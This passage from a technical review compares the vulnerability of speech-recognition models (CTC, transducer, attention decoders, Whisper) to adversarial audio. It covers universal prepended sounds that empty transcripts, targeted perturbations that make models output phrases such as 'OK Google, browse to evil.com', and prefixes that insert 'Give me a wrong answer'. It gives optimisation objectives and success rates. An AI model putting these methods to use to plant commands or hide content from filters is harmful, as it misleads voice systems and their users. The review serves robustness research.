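The gap is wider when loudness is considered alongside success rates. The prepended sound that emptied the attention model's transcripts peaked at about 1/35 of the speech's amplitude, while the transducer's peaked at two thirds of it and still failed more often than not. All four added sounds for the transducer and CTC reached +6 dB, the 16-bit limit for these recordings, so the search used the full amplitude available. Tightening the limit on the transducer's prepended sound to about −12 dB reduced success from 41.2% to 28.6%, and tightening it to −18 dB reduced success to 3.3%. A listener would probably notice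 even the quietest of these sounds, because it plays before the speech and has nothing to mask it.

### How the attention decoder stops early

For one attacked recording, Lu and colleagues plotted the weight that the attention decoder gave to each encoder vector as it wrote each token. These weights normally move along the recording as the transcript grows, but here they stayed on the opening frames, where the planted sound was. The decoder wrote the target, then the end token, and the remaining speech did not affect the transcript.

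The formulas for the two decoders show why an empty transcript is such an easy target. With ∅ for CTC's blank and $y_0$ for the start marker,

$$P_{\text{attention}}(\text{empty} \mid X) = P(\text{end} \mid y_0, H), \qquad P_{\text{CTC}}(\text{empty} \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\varnothing \mid h_t)$$

An attacker has to control only one prediction to silence an attention model, however long the recording is, but has to control one for every encoder vector to silence a CTC model.

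Longer targets reduce this advantage, because the sound has to control every token before the end token. Prepended sounds made the attention model output "hello" on 99.8% of recordings, "carpe diem" on 95.7% and "to be or not to be" on 66.9%. Success dropped to 1.6% when the team extended that last target to ten words, and to zero for a 26-word sentence about Sisyphus. Rare words were harder to produce than common ones. The team also noticed that the learned sounds contained something phonetically similar to the target, so part of the attack may be a distorted voice speaking the phrase.

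### Ten seconds of speech through CTC

If the encoder outputs one vector every 40 milliseconds, a ten-second recording with 25 words produces 250 vectors. A sound added over the first four seconds covers the first 100. Even if it wiped out the ten words spoken in that time, the other 150 vectors would still come from clean speech, and the CTC layer would still transcribe them because it has no end token that could cut them off.

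When the attacker prepends a sound, the encoder outputs 350 vectors, and the audio of all 25 words is unaltered. The attack then depends on the encoder to spread the disturbance from the first 100 vectors to the other 250. If this suppressed each word nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all 25 words would disappear in only $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%, of such recordings.

The transducer also processes audio in order, and its results with added sounds fit this pattern. Success on the empty target dropped sharply once a recording was longer than the four-second sound. With prepended sounds, however, success was about the same at every recording length.

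Lu and colleagues attribute CTC's resistance to its independence assumption. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Conformer encoder can let the planted sound alter every encoder vector. Nor does the assumption separate CTC from the transducer when the target is empty. The transducer's prediction network changes state only when the model writes a symbol, so as long as nothing is written, the probability of an empty transcript is again a product of blanks:

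$$P_{\text{transducer}}(\text{empty} \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\varnothing \mid y_0, h_t)$$

The two formulas have the same structure, yet the prepended attack succeeded on 41.2% of recordings with the transducer and 1.3% with CTC.

For the transducer, Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepended sound drives the decoder into bad recurrent states and makes the alignment fail. When the transcript is empty, the recurrent state never changes, so it cannot be the cause, but the alignment could still fail. Once a transducer has missed the first few words, it has to process the middle of a sentence with no text written so far. That combination is rare in training, and the model may respond by emitting more blanks. CTC's predictions do not depend on the text it has already written, so it cannot fail in this way. This explanation is a conjecture that the experiments do not test.

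### Silence, and noise with no target

The attention model is somewhat fragile even without an attack. When Lu and colleagues put four seconds of digital silence before each recording as a control, the attention model's WER rose from 4.9% to 11.9% and the transducer's from 2.6% to 4.5%, while CTC's stayed at 3.6%. An unusual opening is enough to disturb an attention decoder, although silence alone leaves its transcripts far from empty.

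*OWSM-CTC* (2024), which introduces a large CTC model for transcription and translation, describes similar behaviour. Given random noise, Whisper and another encoder-decoder tended to output text that looked meaningful, while the CTC model produced mostly punctuation marks. The other encoder-decoder also got stuck repeating characters or words on the translation test sets, which the CTC model almost never did.

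CTC was the most vulnerable, though, when the attacker was not aiming for a particular text. Lu and colleagues used the method of *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), which looks for one added sound that raises the loss on the correct transcripts. The WER reached 106.1% for CTC, 87.5% for the transducer and 76.0% for the attention model. A fixed sound can therefore easily ruin a CTC transcript, although the attacker could not dictate the whole of it.

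The attention model's WER of 76.0% also understates how much damage an added sound can do. In the targeted test, a sound with the same length and peak limit emptied 99.4% of the transcripts, which amounts to a WER of about 99%. The untargeted search therefore fell more than 20 points short of a WER that the team had already reached.

One likely reason is that the loss scores each token as if the decoder had written all the earlier ones correctly. A premature end token therefore counts as a single mistake, even though in actual use it cuts off the rest of the transcript. An attacker who only raises the loss has little incentive to look for one.

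*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern with noise made for each recording. The team used a single gradient step to raise the WER of a recurrent model that combines CTC and attention decoders to around 90%. Nearly all the errors were substitutions, and the transcripts stayed about as long as the originals. The model rarely dropped part of a sentence or repeated words in a loop. Its CTC decoder may have helped keep the alignment, but the WER was just as high when the team decoded with attention alone.

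### Inserting a phrase

Exact-match scoring misses one kind of successful attack on CTC models. If a model outputs "thank you" and then transcribes the speech correctly, Lu and colleagues count the attack as a failure, even though the attacker has added words the speaker didn't say.

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, made this insertion the goal. They trained prepended sounds of about one second to make the transcript begin with "Give me a wrong answer" and continue with whatever the person really said:

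$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\delta \oplus x),\; y_p \,\|\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $\delta \oplus x$ is the recording with the sound in front, $y_p$ is the planted phrase, $f(x)$ is the model's normal transcript, and the double bar joins the two texts. On LibriSpeech test recordings, the phrase appeared at the start of 94% to 99.9% of transcripts from five CTC models and 92% to 100% of those from eight encoder-decoders.

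This attack suits CTC models well because the planted sound can add words without changing how the rest of the speech is transcribed. The text after the planted phrase differed from the normal transcript by 1% to 4% of words in the CTC models, and by 10% to 21% in six Whisper models. Not all attention decoders are this sensitive, however. In two encoder-decoders from Meta's Omnilingual family, the difference was about 2%.

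Liu and colleagues replace the whole transcript by using the same early stop that Lu and colleagues observed. Their target was "OK Google, browse to evil.com" followed by the end token, and the decoder's output matched it exactly on 84% to 99.6% of recordings. They report this attack only for encoder-decoders, so it does not test CTC's resistance any further.

### Noise fitted to each recording

Olivier and Raj compared seven models using noise computed separately for each recording. Two had attention decoders, one built from recurrent layers and the other from transformer layers. Both had also been trained with a CTC loss on the encoder, so the researchers could use each encoder alone as a CTC recognizer. This gave each attention model a CTC counterpart with the same encoder weights, a closer match than Lu and colleagues had. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, an encoder trained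 first on unlabelled speech and then with CTC on transcribed speech.

Under untargeted PGD, the encoder-decoders had lower error rates than the CTC models at the same noise level. The results looked quite different under the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, which the two researchers ran on 100 recordings. They also ran a genetic attack, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations and repeatedly varies the ones that raise the loss most. It computes no gradients and counts any wrong transcript as a success.

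| Model | Clean WER | Carlini-Wagner success | Carlini-Wagner SNR | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, attention | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| Recurrent, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer, attention | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
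| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

The attack made every model with a transformer encoder output the attacker's sentence every time, whichever decoder it had, at noise levels that Olivier and Raj consider roughly imperceptible. The transformer with an attention decoder took only 3 dB more noise to fool than the CTC version, or about 1.4 times the amplitude. Against the recurrent attention model, the attack failed on a third of the recordings, and the average noise was loud, at a fifth of the speech's amplitude.

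Transformers resisted PGD better than recurrent models did but were easier targets for Carlini-Wagner. Olivier and Raj have no firm explanation for this reversal.

### Misleading gradients

Olivier and Raj suspect that the encoder-decoders' advantage under PGD is partly illusory. These models have more layers, and depth can make gradients less useful to an attacker. Carlini-Wagner handles this problem better. It also ran for 5,000 steps, compared with 100 for PGD, so the extra steps could account for some of the difference between the two attacks' results.

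The genetic attack offers a rough check because poor gradients cannot hinder it. The encoder-decoders' advantage disappears under this attack. WER rose by 20.5 points for the recurrent attention model and 18.1 for its CTC counterpart, and by 17.5 and 14.8 points, respectively, for the transformers. The differences are small for 100 recordings, and the attack is weak, but the results don't support the idea that attention decoders are harder to damage.

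A clearer sign comes from Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*. They compared a CTC model, DeepSpeech 2, with an attention-based transformer, using both a single gradient step and a seven-step PGD. They limited the noise to 0.01 of full scale:

| Model | WER after one step | WER after seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 (CTC) | 77.9% | 97.5% |
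| Transformer (attention) | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| The same transformer design, without label smoothing | 22.2% | 58.6% |

With white-box access, a seven-step attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists the opposite result as a sign of masked gradients, since it suggests that the longer attack got stuck. One step did more damage to the transformer than seven until the team retrained it without label smoothing, a common technique that discourages a model from being fully certain of any token. After retraining, seven steps did far more damage than one. At least some of the transformer's resistance to PGD therefore came from its training rather than its decoder.

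Żelasko and colleagues also ran Qin and colleagues' stronger targeted attack, which brought the WER against the attacker's sentence down to 4.0% for the transformer and 5.1% for DeepSpeech 2. The two models may have needed noise of different loudness, because the search started from a limit of 0.75 for the transformer and 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2.

The recurrent attention model's 66% does not seem typical of its kind, either. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on four designs from the same toolkit, with 300 recordings each. Without augmentation in training, two recurrent attention models output the target in 88% and 98% of cases. The two differed mainly in vocabulary size and in the separate language model each used. The attack needed an average of 454 steps to succeed against the first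 and 107 against the second. It succeeded every time against a transformer, after just 19 steps and with the quietest noise of the four designs.

### Why the two rankings differ

Masked gradients cannot explain Lu and colleagues' main result, because the attention model was the one that looked weak. Poor gradients could explain why the targeted attack failed on CTC, and Lu and colleagues tried only one search method. But the same CTC model had the highest error rate in the untargeted test, so its gradients did lead to sounds that caused errors. Lu and colleagues also report no trouble with vanishingly small gradients after tuning the number of recordings per step.

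In both studies, untargeted attacks that raised the loss did less harm to attention models than to CTC models. But in Lu and colleagues' study, a far more harmful sound demonstrably existed, so the PGD ranking is weak evidence that attention decoders are robust.

The targeted results differ because the tasks were different. Olivier and Raj chose target sentences close in length to the original, so making the decoder stop early did not help the attacker. Their noise covered the whole recording, so CTC had no clean audio left to transcribe. Silencing a CTC model is easy when the attacker can tailor the noise to the recording. The noise that silenced DeepSpeech in *Audio Adversarial Examples* was about 40 dB quieter than Lu and colleagues' universal sound, which emptied only 1.3% of transcripts.

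Noise fitted to one recording also fails as a universal sound. For each of five recordings, Lu and colleagues computed noise that would empty the attention model's transcript. On the cleaner test set, these five sounds emptied 0.7% of transcripts on average. To find a sound that exploits the attention decoder's weakness reliably, the attacker has to optimize over many recordings.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) ran both kinds of untargeted attack, per-recording PGD and universal noise, on the same models at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB. Of the nine English models in its main comparison, a large wav2vec 2.0 had the smallest rise in WER under PGD (31.1 points) and the largest under universal noise (16.6 points). Whisper's base model had the largest rise under PGD (88.5 points) and the smallest under universal noise (2.7 points). Resistance to one kind of attack therefore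 seems to be a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

As a group, CTC models did best against adversarial noise in this benchmark, the opposite of Olivier and Raj's PGD ranking. But many of the CTC models were versions of wav2vec 2.0 or its relative HuBERT, which are trained very differently from Whisper. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two Nvidia Parakeet models, each with 1.1 billion parameters, one using CTC and the other a transducer. PGD, which fits noise to each recording, raised their error rates by 71.2 and 69.1 points respectively, so the choice between those two decoders made almost no difference under this attack.

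## Whisper under small perturbations made for each recording

OpenAI based its claim that Whisper is robust on tests with unfamiliar speech and ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj instead used Whisper's published weights to compute faint noise to add to each recording. This attack almost eliminated Whisper's advantage over a similar model trained on far less speech.

### What OpenAI tested

Between 2015 and 2022, the best error rate on LibriSpeech's cleaner test set fell from 5.3% to 1.4%, far below the 5.8% that an earlier study had reported for people. Radford and colleagues asked why models that matched or beat a person on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as that person on other datasets. They suspected that the usual comparison measures different skills in people and models, because a person transcribes the audiobooks without special preparation, whereas the model has trained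 on hundreds of hours from the same collection.

Whisper's developers tested it only on datasets whose training portions they had not used to train it, and concluded that its accuracy and robustness approach those of people. They also added white noise and recorded pub chatter to LibriSpeech recordings at increasing levels. Models trained mainly on LibriSpeech often did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all did worse once the pub noise came within 10 dB of the speech.

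The original Whisper models were trained without data augmentation, which adds artificially altered copies of recordings to the training set. OpenAI relied instead on the variety of the data. It later trained a second large model, large-v2, for longer and with some augmentation. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a 2025 survey, still calls Whisper "inherently robust" to background noise, accents and speaking styles.

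### Noise at a hundredth of the amplitude

In an experiment published in 2022 and revised in 2023, Olivier and Raj attacked nine Whisper models, five multilingual and four English-only. For the untargeted test, they ran 200 steps of PGD on each of 75 recordings from LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, limiting the perturbation's total energy so that the SNR was 35 or 40 dB. One attack on the medium model took about two minutes on a data-centre GPU.

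For comparison, they ran the same attack on a transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit that had trained on LibriSpeech alone. They also measured the error rates under white noise as loud as the speech (0 dB). The table gives the WER for this baseline and the multilingual Whisper models:

| Model | Parameters | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
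| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are useful to compare because they are roughly similar in size and about equally accurate on clean recordings, but Whisper small was trained on about 700 times as much speech. With white noise, Whisper small has a clearly lower error rate, 52.0% against 89.1%. With PGD at 40 dB, the rates are 61.5% and 63.2%, a difference too small to mean much on 75 recordings.

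The English-only version of Whisper small did better, with a WER of 53.9%, so the extra training may have given it a little protection. The SpeechBrain model's WER rose by 12.7 points when the perturbation became 5 dB louder. At that rate, an attacker could cancel a nine-point advantage by making the perturbation a little under 4 dB louder. The SpeechBrain model was trained on LibriSpeech, however, and a test on less familiar speech might have favoured Whisper more.

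With Whisper large, an attacker who chooses the noise can cause about as many errors as white noise does at a hundred times the amplitude. A perturbation at 40 dB, with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude, gave a WER of 34.1%, while white noise with the same amplitude as the speech gave 32.6%. This gap of about 40 dB is smaller than the 52 dB predicted by the linear estimate for a ten-second recording.

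In six of the nine Whisper models, the WER under PGD at 40 dB was within three points of the WER under white noise at 0 dB. In the SpeechBrain model, white noise at 0 dB did far more harm than PGD at 40 dB. Whisper's training thus seems to have prevented much of the damage from random noise but little of the damage from adversarial attacks.

Olivier and Raj also ran PGD with a limit on each sample instead of on the total energy, and every model did worse than in the tests above. They report average SNRs of 38 and 49 dB for these perturbations, which would make this attack much stronger than the one with an energy limit, but those figures look too high. If most samples of the perturbation are near the tighter limit of 0.0015, an SNR of 49 dB requires speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.42 on a scale where the maximum is 1, and read speech is normally much quieter. The figures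 may compare peaks instead of energies, so the results with an energy limit are safer to rely on.

### Making Whisper write a chosen sentence

For the targeted test, Olivier and Raj ran their variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack on 17 recordings, always with the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Each search ran for up to 2,000 steps, or about 25 minutes on the medium model. It began with a limit of 0.1 on the perturbation at every sample and reduced the limit by 30% each time Whisper output the target, up to eight times.

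The standard form of the attack had trouble with Whisper, and the two researchers traced the problem to the first token, which was particularly hard to change. They gave it extra weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,\ell_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{L}\ell_i\Big]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th target token, $L$ is the number of target tokens, and $\lambda = 1$, so the first token counts twice. In a ten-token target, this raises the first token's share of the total weight from 1/10 to 2/11.

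They do not explain why the first token is so hard to change, but the decoder's design suggests a reason. The loss conditions each token on the earlier target tokens, and after "OK" the word "Google" is fairly likely whatever the recording contains. Only special tokens precede the first token, so the perturbation has to overcome the sound of the real first word without earlier text that makes the target word more likely. If this is right, the decoder's language modelling helps the attacker from the second token onward.

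The next table gives the published success rates as counts. The attack on the SpeechBrain model succeeded on all 17 recordings at an average of 37 dB.

| Size | English-only: successes | English-only: SNR | Multilingual: successes | Multilingual: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
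| Medium | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Large | No such model | – | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

With so few recordings, the rates for individual models are very uncertain. The large model's rate of 14 of 17 (82.4%) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 94%. The lowest rate, 9 of 17, has an interval of about 31% to 74%, so even these two intervals overlap.

The scoring is also inconsistent. Olivier and Raj write that they count an attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB, yet they list average SNRs of 29.5 dB for the multilingual medium model and 26.6 dB for the large one. Either these averages include failed attacks, or the researchers did not apply the rule to these two models. If they did not apply it, doing so would reduce the large model's 14 successes, possibly by a lot. At 26.6 dB, the perturbation has about 1/21 of the speech's amplitude, compared with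 1/116 for the English-only tiny model, so a listener is much more likely to notice it.

Uploaded recordings are the natural target for these attacks. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to find hateful content. An untargeted perturbation could hide such content from the filter, and a targeted one could make harmless speech trigger it. (They also attacked Whisper's language detector and tried random smoothing as a defence.)

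### Newer recognizers

*Speech Robust Bench* extends the comparison to more models and a second English dataset, TED talks. Shah and colleagues describe Whisper as the most robust model on average, but that average excludes the adversarial attacks. It covers accents, echo, background noise, special effects and the like, and adjusts the rise in WER for how badly each condition degrades the sound. Whisper large-v2 scored 13.0 and the large wav2vec 2.0 scored 42.4, where lower is better.

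The adversarial scores are increases in WER, in percentage points, averaged over SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. Under PGD, WER rose by 53.6 points for Whisper large-v2 and 31.1 for the large wav2vec 2.0. Shah and colleagues also give Whisper large-v2 a combined adversarial score of 29.9, which averages the 53.6 with a rise of 6.2 points under universal noise. The combined score therefore greatly understates the model's vulnerability to noise fitted to a recording. The low figure for universal noise is also limited reassurance, because the same search method failed to find a far more damaging sound in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

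Wav2vec 2.0's lead under PGD comes entirely from one dataset:

| Model | PGD rise, LibriSpeech | PGD rise, TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 points | 63.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 44.3 points | 17.9 points |

On LibriSpeech the two are equally robust. Shah and colleagues note that most wav2vec models hold up better on TED talks and Whisper on LibriSpeech, but they don't explain why. The attack may have failed to find perturbations that would have fooled the wav2vec models on TED talks. In Olivier and Raj's earlier comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack always succeeded against the same kind of wav2vec model at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 dB, so the louder noise allowed at 10 or 20 dB should be more than enough on TED talks too.

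The benchmark includes two families of Nvidia recognizers released after Whisper large-v2, Canary and Parakeet, and their greater accuracy evidently did not protect them from PGD. Canary, an encoder-decoder with a billion parameters, topped a public accuracy ranking at the time. Its WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings was 1.7%, against 3.9% for Whisper large-v2, but PGD raised it by 61.7 points, 18 more than it raised Whisper's. The Parakeet models also lost more accuracy than Whisper large-v2 in the overall PGD scores.

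All of these figures probably understate what an attacker could do. Olivier and Raj's PGD attacks raised Whisper large's WER on LibriSpeech by 43.7 points at 35 dB alone. The benchmark's rise of 43.6 points is an average over four levels, three of which allow louder perturbations than 35 dB does. The two results are also close for Whisper small (73.4 and 71.1 points) and medium (48.0 and 51.9). An attacker allowed ten times the amplitude or more should do considerably better, so either the benchmark's version of PGD is weaker or the search often gets stuck.

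A more recent experiment on Whisper small also suggests that ordinary PGD does less damage than variants of it can. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three white-box attacks on LibriSpeech recordings. PGD produced a WER of 61.1%. A version with momentum, which lets earlier gradients influence each step, reached 77.7%, and a version that also draws on gradients at nearby points reached 78.8%. The comparison supports this conclusion only if all three attacks had the same noise limit.

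Liao and colleagues used Whisper's large model only to test transfer, and the newest Whisper in *Speech Robust Bench* is large-v2. The literature seems to have no white-box results of this kind for large-v3, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### Do size and training data help?

Under PGD, bigger Whisper models make fewer errors. In Olivier and Raj's test at 40 dB, the WER fell from 96.1% for tiny to 34.1% for large, which has 40 times as many parameters. Shah and colleagues found the same order on LibriSpeech, where PGD raised the WER by 96.7 points for base, 71.1 for small, 51.9 for medium and 43.6 for large-v2. On TED talks, the improvement stopped at medium, whose WER rose by 61.3 points, against 63.6 for large-v2. Size also did not help HuBERT, where the larger of two models lost slightly more accuracy than the smaller one on both datasets.

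Some of the apparent gain may arise because deeper models give the attack less useful gradients, as Olivier and Raj suspected. Whisper tiny has four encoder layers and four decoder layers, and large has 32 of each, yet the attack used 200 steps on every model. A fairer test would strengthen the attack on the deeper models until more steps stopped helping.

The success rate of the targeted attacks shows no such trend. Attacks on larger multilingual models did require louder noise, with the average SNR falling from 36.6 dB for tiny to 26.6 dB for large, but the SNR hardly changed with size in the English-only models.

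Olivier and Raj also varied the constant $c$, which penalizes loud noise in their objective, using 0.25 for tiny and base and 1 for the larger models. A stronger penalty makes the target harder to reach, so it could explain why successes fell between base and small, from 17 to 14 in the English-only models and from 13 to 9 in the multilingual ones. It cannot explain why the noise was louder, because a stronger penalty should have made it quieter. With $c$ held at 1, the average amplitude needed still almost doubled from multilingual small to multilingual large. This is the best evidence in the paper that size makes targeted attacks harder, but it comes from three models and a few recordings.

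The evidence that multilingual training helps is somewhat stronger. Across the four sizes that exist in both versions, the attack succeeded in 60 of 68 trials on English-only models and 47 of 68 on multilingual ones, and it needed louder noise against the multilingual models at every size. The trials are not independent, since they reuse the same 17 recordings, but the direction of the difference is consistent. The multilingual models' different vocabulary of word pieces may explain the difference instead of the languages themselves, because it changes the tokens an attacker has to produce.

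Any advantage the multilingual models had against targeted attacks did not extend to untargeted ones. At 40 dB, the multilingual tiny and small models each did about eight points worse than their English-only counterparts, while for base and medium the two versions were nearly equal. Olivier and Raj say only that multilingual training "could" help against targeted attacks.

Shah and colleagues fitted a trend across all their models and found that the amount of training data had only a minor influence on robustness, adversarial or otherwise. Those models differ in many other ways, so the finding is weak by itself, but it agrees with the close match between Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model.

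PGD raised Whisper large-v2's WER by 65.0 points on Spanish audiobooks, compared with 43.6 on English ones, and Whisper base's by 159.5 points, compared with 96.7. Whisper was trained on far more English than Spanish, so more training data in a language may make it somewhat more robust in that language. However, the Spanish recordings come from a different collection and Whisper was less accurate on them before the attack, which could also explain part of the difference.

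### Does only the loudness matter?

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) claim in *SOUNDBREAK* that speech recognizers respond mainly to the magnitude of a perturbation and much less to its structure, which seems to conflict with these experiments. If they are right, an attacker would gain little from computing the noise instead of just making it louder.

The team optimized their attacks on VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos and has a different audio encoder from Whisper's. Each attack was a single ten-second sound, optimized from a recording of bells and looped over longer audio. The team then added these sounds to LibriSpeech recordings and gave the combined audio to Whisper large-v2, without using Whisper's gradients. The experiment therefore measures how well sounds made for another model transfer to Whisper, not how Whisper responds to noise designed for it.

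The sounds were also very loud. The next table lists four of the seven attacks, with an SNR that ignores differences in overall volume. The distortion score compares spectrograms using a measure designed for images, and a higher score means a more noticeable change.

| Aim of the attack on VideoLLaMA2 | Distortion score | SNR | Rise in Whisper's WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 0.22 | −11.5 dB | 97.2 points |
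| All six aims together | 0.14 | −6.2 dB | 49.1 points |
| Change the audio encoder's output | 0.08 | −1.8 dB | 95.9 points |
| Draw attention away from the video | 0.07 | −1.0 dB | 10.0 points |

The claim about magnitude does not fit these numbers. The encoder attack did nearly ten times as much damage as the attack on video attention, with almost the same distortion. The combined attack was louder than the encoder attack but did about half as much damage. In an appendix, Hussain and colleagues themselves attribute the encoder attack's effect to structured weaknesses in the audio representation rather than brute force.

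A sound that disrupts one audio encoder may well disrupt another, which would explain why this attack carried over to Whisper so well. The test doesn't establish that, because *SOUNDBREAK* reports no results for random noise at the same level. Olivier and Raj's white noise results allow a rough comparison, although the distortion values in *SOUNDBREAK* seem to come from the video soundtracks and may differ on LibriSpeech. In Olivier and Raj's test, white noise as loud as the speech raised Whisper large's WER by 31 points, three times as much as the attack on video attention did and a third as much as the attack on the encoder did.

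## Sounds that make Whisper stop at once or never stop

The audio affects how likely Whisper's decoder is to produce its end token. An attacker can therefore raise that probability to stop the decoder before it has written anything, or lower it to keep the decoder writing after the speaker has finished.

In 2024, Raina and colleagues used a 0.64-second noise to make Whisper stop transcribing at once on nearly every recording they tried. Making Whisper keep transcribing has proved harder. An attack that slowed another recognizer by a factor of 40 slowed Whisper by a factor of only about 1.7.

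### Only the first token matters

If the end token comes right after Whisper's opening special tokens, the transcript is empty. Raina and colleagues looked for one short sound $\delta$ that makes this as likely as possible on all $J$ training recordings at once:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid \delta \oplus x^{(j)},\, y_0\big)$$

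Here $\delta \oplus x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th recording with the sound added to the front, and $y_0$ is the opening special tokens. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the sound quieter than typical speech. Because the objective is a product, a single recording on which the end token is very unlikely makes the whole value small, which focuses the search on recordings that the sound doesn't yet mute.

When Olivier and Raj tried to make Whisper write a chosen sentence, the first token was the hardest to change. An attacker who wants an empty transcript has to change only that token. *Audio Adversarial Examples* had already used silence as a target in 2018, and Lu and colleagues had emptied an attention model's transcripts with a four-second prepended sound, before Raina and colleagues presented muting as a new objective. Raina and colleagues' sound is much shorter, and it works on Whisper, which many products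 use.

The team computed a separate sound for each of eight models, covering the English-only and multilingual versions of the tiny, base, small and medium sizes. This took under half an hour on a data-centre GPU for tiny and more than eight hours for medium. They used about five hours of LibriSpeech for training and tested the sounds on 2,939 other LibriSpeech recordings. The success rate ranged from 97.8% for multilingual medium to 99.7% for English-only tiny. The average transcript shrank from almost 18 words to between 0.04 and 0.56, depending on the model. Random noise of the same length at the start of a recording did not mute Whisper.

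Two details suggest that the sounds act on the end token. The team trained them with timestamps off, but the sounds still worked with timestamps on, when Whisper writes a start time first and the decoder is in a slightly different state. The team also confirmed that Whisper's no-speech detector never flagged the attacked recordings as having no speech. An operator could therefore look for recordings in which Whisper detects speech but writes no words, although an adaptive attacker might well get around that check.

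Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is short and quiet, but they report no listening test. The sound's energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so a person would probably hear a brief burst of static.

### Why long recordings escape

The few recordings that the sounds did not mute were mostly long. Without the attack, their transcripts averaged between 31 and 79 words, depending on the model, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. The attack still shortened these transcripts, from 75 words to 11 for multilingual tiny and from 43 to 25 for multilingual medium. Nearly all the errors were deletions, so Whisper dropped part of the speech and transcribed the rest mostly correctly.

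To see what determined the outcome, the team measured saliency, or how strongly a small change in one part of the audio would alter the probability of the first token $\tilde y_1$ that Whisper actually wrote:

$$s_\delta = \big\|\nabla_{\delta}\, P(\tilde y_1 \mid \delta \oplus x,\, y_0)\big\|_2, \qquad s_x = \big\|\nabla_{x}\, P(\tilde y_1 \mid \delta \oplus x,\, y_0)\big\|_2$$

The first value is for the planted sound and the second for the speech. These are the averages for the multilingual tiny and medium models:

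| Model | Outcome | Saliency of the sound | Saliency of the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Muted | 835 | 4.8 |
| Tiny | Not muted | 101 | 192 |
| Medium | Muted | 3,371 | 143 |
| Medium | Not muted | 314 | 803 |

When the attack worked, the first token depended almost entirely on the planted sound, even though the speech lasted about ten times as long. When it failed, the sound's saliency dropped and the speech's rose in all eight models. The speech then had the higher saliency in five models, but the sound still did in English-only base and both versions of small, although Raina and colleagues report that the speech mattered more. The comparison between successes and failures is a little uneven, because $\tilde y_1$ is the end token in the successes and usually something else in the failures.

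Saliency does not explain why the length of the recording matters. One plausible reason is that the sound covers only 32 of the encoder's positions, at 20 milliseconds each, while a six-second recording adds about 300 positions of speech and a 25-second one adds 1,250. The longer recording would then give the decoder far more evidence that there is something to transcribe.

Whisper's 30-second window may also explain some of the attack's failures. On multilingual tiny, the attack failed on only about 12 recordings. These lasted an estimated 26 seconds on average, based on the test set's average speaking rate of nearly three words per second, so some probably ran past the first window. The planted sound affects only that window, and Whisper would transcribe the next one normally. This can't explain the roughly 65 failures on medium, which averaged about 15 seconds. But it would matter a great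 deal for podcasts and meetings, which are much longer than any of the team's test recordings.

### Other recordings, other tasks, other models

The sounds worked almost as well on English speech from other sources: TED talks, BBC television and a set of volunteer recordings called Artie Bias. The lowest rate for any model on any of the three was 92.4%. Results were much worse when the team asked the multilingual models to translate foreign speech into English:

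| Model | LibriSpeech | Lowest, other English sets | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 99.5% | 97.4% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
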